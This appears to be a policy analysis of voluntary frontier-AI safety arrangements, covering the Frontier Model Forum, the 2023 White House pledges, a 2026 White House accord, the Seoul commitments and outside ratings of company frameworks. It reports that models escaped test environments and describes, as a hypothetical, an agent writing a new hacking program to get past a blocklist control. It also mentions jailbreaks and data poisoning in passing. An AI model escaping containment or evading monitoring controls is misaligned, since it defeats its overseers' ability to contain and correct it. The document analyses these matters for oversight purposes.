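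| Contribution | A commitment to join in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years | Very little, because attendance and individual fees are not public |

The conditions about documents are the easiest to check, but they require little. The Forum sets no minimum content for the guidelines, so a vague text might pass. A review process qualifies if it "may lead to" a delay, even if it has never caused one. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns in September 2026, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate. A cancellation is some evidence that a company is willing to hold a model back. If a company has never cancelled a release, outsiders can't tell whether its models were safe or its reviewers approve everything.

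The condition on outside research requires applicants to support evaluations by people they do not employ. But the published text doesn't require that evaluators be free to publish their findings, or that someone other than the developer pay them. The Forum also doesn't publish applications, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it judged the evidence from the two companies that joined after the founders.

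### A looser definition of a frontier model

The founders' first criteria were shorter. Their joint announcement of July 2023, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute. It did not require them to publish guidelines or commit for a fixed number of years.

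The 2023 definition of a frontier model was much stricter, however, requiring a model to exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this would have admitted only companies with a model better than any that already existed. The four founders could hardly all have met that requirement at once with the products they were selling.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best of those older models scores 60 on a set of tests, and a rival has just released one that scores 90. A developer whose model scores 65 meets the current definition but would have failed the original one. Once the rival's model has been widely deployed for a year, the developer needs a model that scores above 90 to qualify. The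 Forum does not say whether an existing member that fell behind would have to leave.

The Forum says it chose a broad definition so that more organisations could contribute. It doesn't name the tests, which gives it some discretion in close cases. It accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities as well as ordinary benchmarks. A model's skill at cyberattacks could therefore help its developer qualify, which makes the safety conditions even more important.

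The capability condition is also looser about deployment. Members must now be able to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale, whereas the founders required both. This could let in a cloud company that mainly runs other developers' models. But the introduction to the same criteria still uses the phrase "develop and deploy", so it is unclear how much the Forum meant to change.

### Six members

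In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024, and as of September 2026 the Forum's *Publications*, a list of its papers and news, showed no company joining after them. In November 2026 the text of the Forum's home page named only the four founders, but the Forum has not announced that Amazon or Meta left.

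Several well-known developers are not members, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. The reasons are not public, and some may never have applied. Zhipu would also face a legal obstacle because it is on the US Entity List, so American members might need a licence to send it some warnings.

Membership is a weak indicator of a company's attitude to regulation. Meta belongs to the Forum but refused to sign the EU code, while xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter and is not a member. The Forum's six members did score highest when Wang and colleagues rated companies on their earlier pledges to the White House, but this doesn't show that joining made them more careful.

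### Competitors on the board

Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director, according to its US tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*. At the end of that year, the founders' directors were Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Nicklas Lundblad of Google. The fifth director was Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

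The return lists four of the five directors as independent. On this form, "independent" mainly means that a director takes no pay from the organisation and has no significant business with it. A Google employee can therefore count as independent even though Google helps to fund the Forum.

Membership dues brought in $2 million that year, nearly all of the Forum's income. If the four founders had shared this equally, each would have paid $500,000. The Forum spent about $1 million, roughly a fifth of it on lawyers. It has the tax status of a business league, which is usual for American trade associations, and says it does not lobby. It does send comments to US government agencies, and in June 2026 it testified before a House subcommittee.

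The Forum said in its tax return that it had set up an application process for new members, but it has not published who decides on applications. The board probably does, since the Forum also states there that no governance decisions are reserved for the members or need their approval. Either way, an applicant has to persuade its competitors, who may be good judges of its technical ability but also have a commercial interest in how it fares.

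Siviq's copy of the return also describes a conflict-of-interest policy. Every director must agree to it in writing each year, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. These disclosures could reveal that a director owned shares in one of the Forum's suppliers. The policy does not address the larger conflict, which is that most directors work for companies whose products the Forum writes guidance about.

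The Forum has no public rule for reviewing, suspending or expelling a member, although it may have one in its internal documents. Fladgate reports that four of the six members, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped from test environments. The Forum's list of news that month did not mention a review of any of them, and its latest item was from February. The board could have discussed the escapes in private, but a customer who took membership as a sign of good safety practice could not find out whether the Forum still judged these members' practices to be good. The capability condition also makes it harder for the Forum to threaten anyone with expulsion.

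### What members tell each other

Members have more to gain from the Forum's information-sharing agreement than from the label. All of them had signed it by March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
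- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping to develop biological weapons or by letting a model act without human control.

If one member finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can send the details to the other five, which can test and repair their own models before the technique spreads. But sharing is voluntary, so the member can keep quiet, perhaps because the flaw is embarrassing or the repair gives it an advantage. When the agreement began, only members could take part, so a developer outside the Forum would not have received the warning even if its model had the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*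 still listed the same three categories in June 2026.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It believes the exchanges have made members' models safer, which is plausible, but the update does not give the number of warnings or describe any flaw that a member fixed because of one. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but the Forum could still publish how many warnings members sent in a year and how quickly the recipients acted on them.

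The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments. The government channels would matter because the existing agreement does not replace reports to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing between companies and reporting to authorities serve different purposes, and that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The distinction is sound, because an engineer at a rival company needs the technical details of an attack at once, whereas a regulator needs to know what harm it did and whether the developer should have prevented it. But because the two are separate, a member can share everything the Forum asks for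 without telling any public body.

### Whether a small group is an advantage

Companies are more likely to reveal a weakness to a few known recipients than to a crowd. With six members, a leak would be easier to trace, and each recipient has its own secrets to protect. The capability condition also helps ensure that recipients of a warning understand it and have a model to repair. A larger body open to anyone would struggle to offer this, and public committees such as SC 42 are a poor place to describe a working attack. This is a strong case for using a small group like the Forum to share secrets, but not necessarily to write guidance that others will follow.

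The Forum has also helped produce work that outsiders can use. Its *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* reports that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, including a test of models' abilities in virology.

Self-regulation is hardest to defend in the Forum's guidance. In November 2026 the Forum was seeking comments on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that closely resembled one Anthropic had proposed in July, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware. The publication could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write the draft.

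People who might be harmed by an unsafe model have no seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. In 2023 the founders promised to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" and to consult civil society and governments. In May 2024 the Forum still described both as plans. Its current governance description mentions the executive director and the operating board of company representatives, but no advisory board. Outsiders can comment on some drafts, but this gives them less influence than a permanent seat would.

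Competition law limits what the members can do together. They are unlikely to harm customers by warning each other about a jailbreak, but might do so by agreeing to delay their products. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and that this could look like "moat digging". He worried that coordination would entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

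Ferguson's argument would also apply to strict admission rules, especially if members received safety information that their rivals needed and could not get elsewhere. He was not attacking the Forum's agreement, which the Forum says it designed to comply with antitrust law. Expelling a company would also carry antitrust risk, because competitors who jointly shut out a rival can be accused of a boycott. An independent panel that judged members against published criteria would be easier to defend than a vote by their competitors.

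### A second body with three of the same companies

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, fellow founders of the Forum, on a new standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

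The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do more checking than the Forum. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, says the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, approve auditors and specify how developers should carry out earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself.

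The membership rules were also unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry and leave these developers with little say in the standards. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

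The model for the authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The AI companies have not said what their authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and no law would require a developer to join.

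## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. President Biden's commerce secretary and chief of staff convened this second round, according to a White House fact sheet reposted by Longterm Wiki. Apple signed in July 2024, after unveiling its Apple Intelligence features. The White House has not made public how it chose which companies to approach, and there is no sign that it examined their safety records first.

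The promises applied only to future generative models above a certain level of capability, which the White House changed between the first two rounds. In July they covered models more powerful overall than anything yet released, including GPT-4, so a company that trailed OpenAI could have signed without ever building a model they covered. In September they covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in the next flagship model from a smaller developer such as Cohere. A new model that was weaker than its maker's best, such as a cheap version for phones, still fell outside.

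The companies agreed to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. The table lists them with the average scores that Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signatories in 2025.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To attack their own models, and have outside experts do so, in search of dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
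| Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | To protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Content provenance | To mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
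| Public reporting | To publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study harms such as bias, and to protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate workers and citizens | 35% |

Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required the companies to tell the public anything, and nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept any of them.

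### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee copying a model's weights. They used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point if this material contained enough evidence that the company had done what the indicator described. With 16 companies, there were 480 scores in total. Two researchers scored every case separately, citing a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 scores (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

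The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. IBM scored highest among the other companies, with 53%, and Apple came last, with four points (13%).

Companies did best where they had a commercial reason to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

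The study contains two average scores for the commitment on model weight security, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has all three available points in the detailed tables but is listed in the text among the companies with none. With either figure, this commitment had the lowest average of the eight.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

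A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, especially on the security of weights, because a company that details how it guards them may help someone steal them. Companies therefore have their best excuse for silence on the commitment with the lowest average. However, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much risk.

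The points do not prove good conduct either. Half of the companies made no models that produced audio or images, so they automatically received all four points for content provenance. Such a company could have matched Apple's total of four points without taking any action. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

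The Forum's members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. A small part of this gap comes from how the researchers scored one indicator, whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks. They awarded it largely for membership of the Forum. Without that indicator, the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 32.

The study still cannot show whether membership improved the companies' conduct, through shared guidance or peer pressure, or whether companies that already documented their safety work well were more likely to join, particularly as the Forum asks applicants for published guidelines. The members also include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford staff to write such documents. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A better test would have been to score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined, and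 to compare the change with that at companies that stayed outside.

They also found that the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. They suggest that the July group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. But the July signers were the six founding or future members of the Forum plus Inflection, which scored only 37%. One company outside the Forum is too few to separate the advantage of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum.

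The scores also do not measure the effect of the pledge itself. A developer that was already having outsiders test its models by attacking them before 2023 earned the same point as one that started because it had signed. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what the companies did before signing, and preferably what similar companies did without a pledge.

### The accord of September 2026

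The Trump administration also began with a voluntary approach. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met leading AI companies in August but did not publish the resulting framework, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The group argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on AI legislation, and that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews these models.

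On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House published. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. All but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

It is only partly known how the White House arrived at these six. The companies' executives drafted the principles themselves, according to remarks by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir. Nobody has said publicly whether they declined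 or the White House never asked them. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is the most surprising, because it signed in 2023 and belongs to the Forum.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
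2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer could be the strongest, since a board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive who ignores an auditor. But directors are responsible for the company's interests, so they may hesitate to delay a profitable model. Some chief executives can also replace the directors who oversee them, as Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he has long controlled most of the shareholder votes.

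### What the accord leaves open

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and presumably pays the bill, as the plants in Gujarat originally did. The accord calls the auditor "independent" without defining the word. It does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, or prohibit hiring a firm that helped design the controls.

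The auditor's task is also narrow. Suppose a developer builds a control that blocks its agents from running any program on a list of known hacking programs. An auditor can confirm that it blocks every program on the list. If an agent then writes a new program and uses it to break into another company's network, the control has still operated as intended. An auditor might criticise the list as too short, but the accord does not require this. In the 2023 commitments, by contrast, the companies promised that independent experts would take part in attacking the models themselves.

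The auditor reports its findings to the board committee. Companies do not have to publish the findings, give them to the government or share them with the other signatories. They could at least publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the overall conclusion without helping an attacker.

If an auditor finds a fault, the company should correct it, but the accord sets no deadline. The company does not have to hold back a model in the meantime, and it faces no fine or expulsion if it does nothing. This is weaker enforcement than under ISO/IEC 42001, whose certifiers can withdraw a certificate. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner and colleagues. Competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures, and the expertise to recognise them. But the accord gives them no right to inspect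 each other's controls, and all six may prefer to stay silent if a scandal at one company would bring regulation for everyone.

The accord may have legal consequences that it does not mention. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For example, someone harmed by a model could argue in court that its developer was careless not to have an outside auditor when its main rivals had promised to hire one. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor might also be accused of deceiving its customers.

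Complying with the accord also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

### Deadlines, but no named auditors

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Auditing models was not among the tasks announced. On the day of the signing, Trump had also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but there was no public sign of it by early December.

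Members of the force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to put the accord into practice. The companies agreed to a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls.
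- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The timetable is an improvement on a text that had no dates, and outsiders can look for the announcements due in December. The White House's use of "hire" also supports the view that companies will select and pay their own auditors. But the order of the steps is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due.

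The report of the meeting did not name any auditors or new signatories. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report. This could give the Forum a larger role in checking companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but have not signed the accord, while Nvidia and xAI have signed it but have not been announced as Forum members. If the Forum's board drafts the auditing standards, Amazon and Microsoft may help decide how to check compliance with the accord, while Nvidia and xAI may have no vote.

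### The two pledges against the study's recommendations

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges. The first is to word each commitment precisely, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it. Much of the 2023 text does not meet this standard. For example, the researchers could not tell what a company had to do to "protect children", and they blamed such vague wording for many of their initial disagreements over scores.

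The accord is more precise about who should do the checking, and it is easy to tell whether a company has an external auditor and a board committee. It is no more precise about how good a company's controls must be, since any developer can call its own "robust". The minimum standards due in January could fix this if they include measurable requirements, such as how quickly a company must detect an agent that has left its test environment.

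The second recommendation is to fit commitments to each company's role. In 2023 the White House asked all 16 signatories for essentially the same things, including tight security for model weights at companies that mostly did not develop models. Wang and colleagues prefer a 2024 set of pledges on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties suited to their platforms.

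The six signatories of the accord have more in common, so a single text suits them better. But Meta and Nvidia have released models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. They cannot monitor the use of these models as OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT, and the accord does not explain how companies that release such models should carry out the first layer. It is also unclear exactly which companies the accord covers. Crowell & Moring observes that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and that far more companies deploy them than train them.

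The accord requires less than the 2023 commitments did on the third recommendation, public verification. The earlier signatories promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. Signatories of the accord need not publish anything, though Zuckerberg described its purpose in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) as giving the American people and customers confidence in the technology. A company that was audited every month but kept the results private would score zero in a study like that of Wang and colleagues.

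Researchers suggest that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making a pledge. For the accord, the report would be due at the end of March 2027. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, and the researchers recommend it as a model for other developers. Such a page contains only the company's own claims, but outsiders can use it to see which claims to check.

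## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a pledge by companies to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model that was too dangerous. Most of the companies that had made pledges to the White House were American, but the Seoul signatories also included companies from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

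### How 20 companies came to sign

The two governments hosting the summit collected the signatures themselves. The UK government said they had "secured" commitments from 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. It described them as the most significant AI companies in the world, but mentioned no condition for signing and did not explain how the governments had chosen them. There is no sign that officials examined any company's safety record.

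Officials do not seem to have tested the companies' technical ability either. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM and Samsung were not competing to build the most capable model in 2024, so apart from the duty to publish a framework, the commitments may not have applied to them. The Frontier Model Forum would have asked them for evidence of what they could build.

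The signatories also disagreed about which dangers mattered most. The pledge is about severe risks, but Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed it by praising the growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias.

On 7 February 2025 the British government added more signatories, according to the update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Signatories were supposed to have published their frameworks by the Paris summit, which began three days later. The update history shows no removals, so companies that missed the deadline apparently stayed on the list.

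At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

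### What they promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. These are the main duties:

- **Thresholds:** Each company sets the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose the level and gives examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.
- **Assessment:** The company assesses risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. It considers the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
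- **Halting:** The company continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model "at all".
- **Transparency:** The company reports publicly on how it carries out these promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. It also explains what part, if any, outsiders play in checking its conduct.

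The companies affirmed eight further practices, which closely match the 2023 pledges to the White House.

OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows how a threshold is supposed to work. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model, so it would have to hold the model back if tests showed that users could easily get around them. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

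However, the company judges itself at every step, and it can also change the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds and released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

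The Seoul text creates no body to check compliance, no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory. Companies should share sensitive details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Non-profits have therefore done most of the public checking.

### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had 11, one of them xAI's draft. Nvidia's was the twelfth. By December 2025, according to a later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the position was as follows:

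| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |

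The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that two of the six companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had not published one. METR's December list is still the latest count covering all 20 signatories.

Mistral has signed the EU code of practice, which would require it to send a framework to the AI Office if any of its models posed systemic risk. Officials may therefore have seen a framework that the public has not. Sending it to the office would not satisfy the Seoul pledge, which requires companies to publish their frameworks.

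The Seoul signatories promised not to "develop or deploy" an unacceptably risky model, but some of their public frameworks don't cover both. METR checked whether each of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. Those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did both. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. Only six of the 20 signatories had therefore written the whole promise into a public framework.

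METR also found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. This does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk or considering where a model will be used.

Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, among other harms. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting or copying themselves without human control, arguing that research on how likely this is lacks maturity. It is entitled to that view, and it at least gives a reason, while most of the other companies say nothing about the risks they exclude. But a reader who knew only that Cohere had signed a pledge on severe risks would probably expect its framework to cover this one.

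### SaferAI's scores

According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to the plans' content or to whether anyone followed them. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management, has examined the plans' content.

Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, compared the 12 frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, which it could express as a number of deaths or as a scenario. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will"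 do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and hardly any had a process for finding unforeseen kinds of danger. Only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

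The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. To see what was already feasible, they also calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision from any framework on each criterion. This score is 54% in the results section but 51% in the abstract. The difference comes from the group of criteria on risk analysis, where the summary gives a maximum of 28% instead of 39%. The 54% figure looks correct, because 28% is OpenAI's own score for that group. With either figure, a typical company could almost triple its score by copying provisions from existing frameworks.

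The study has a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then ranked it third, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's. But G42 may have scored well because the people who helped it knew what SaferAI looks for.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' wider conduct as well as their frameworks. Its summer 2026 index grades nine developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the commitments at Seoul.

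The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing and the harm that models already cause. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

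| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not rated | Not rated |
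| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Magic | 11% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's tables and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, which corresponds to a C+.

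Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top for frameworks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would provide, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, although the experts did their own grading. The ratings differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues marked DeepMind down for discretionary wording and gave Meta credit for describing in detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

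The institute's experts were most critical of how companies make decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. The experts found that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to act on its thresholds, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### What the raters can't see

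Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little will score badly, and a company with a well-written framework will score well even if it ignores it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The study also checks whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high.

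The institute's index does consider conduct, but it relies mostly on what companies and journalists have published. The institute can't assess how well developers protect their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose this. Anthropic reported in its survey response that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the institute had to rely on the company's account. OpenAI usefully admitted in the survey that some outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left the risks of that period largely unassessed.

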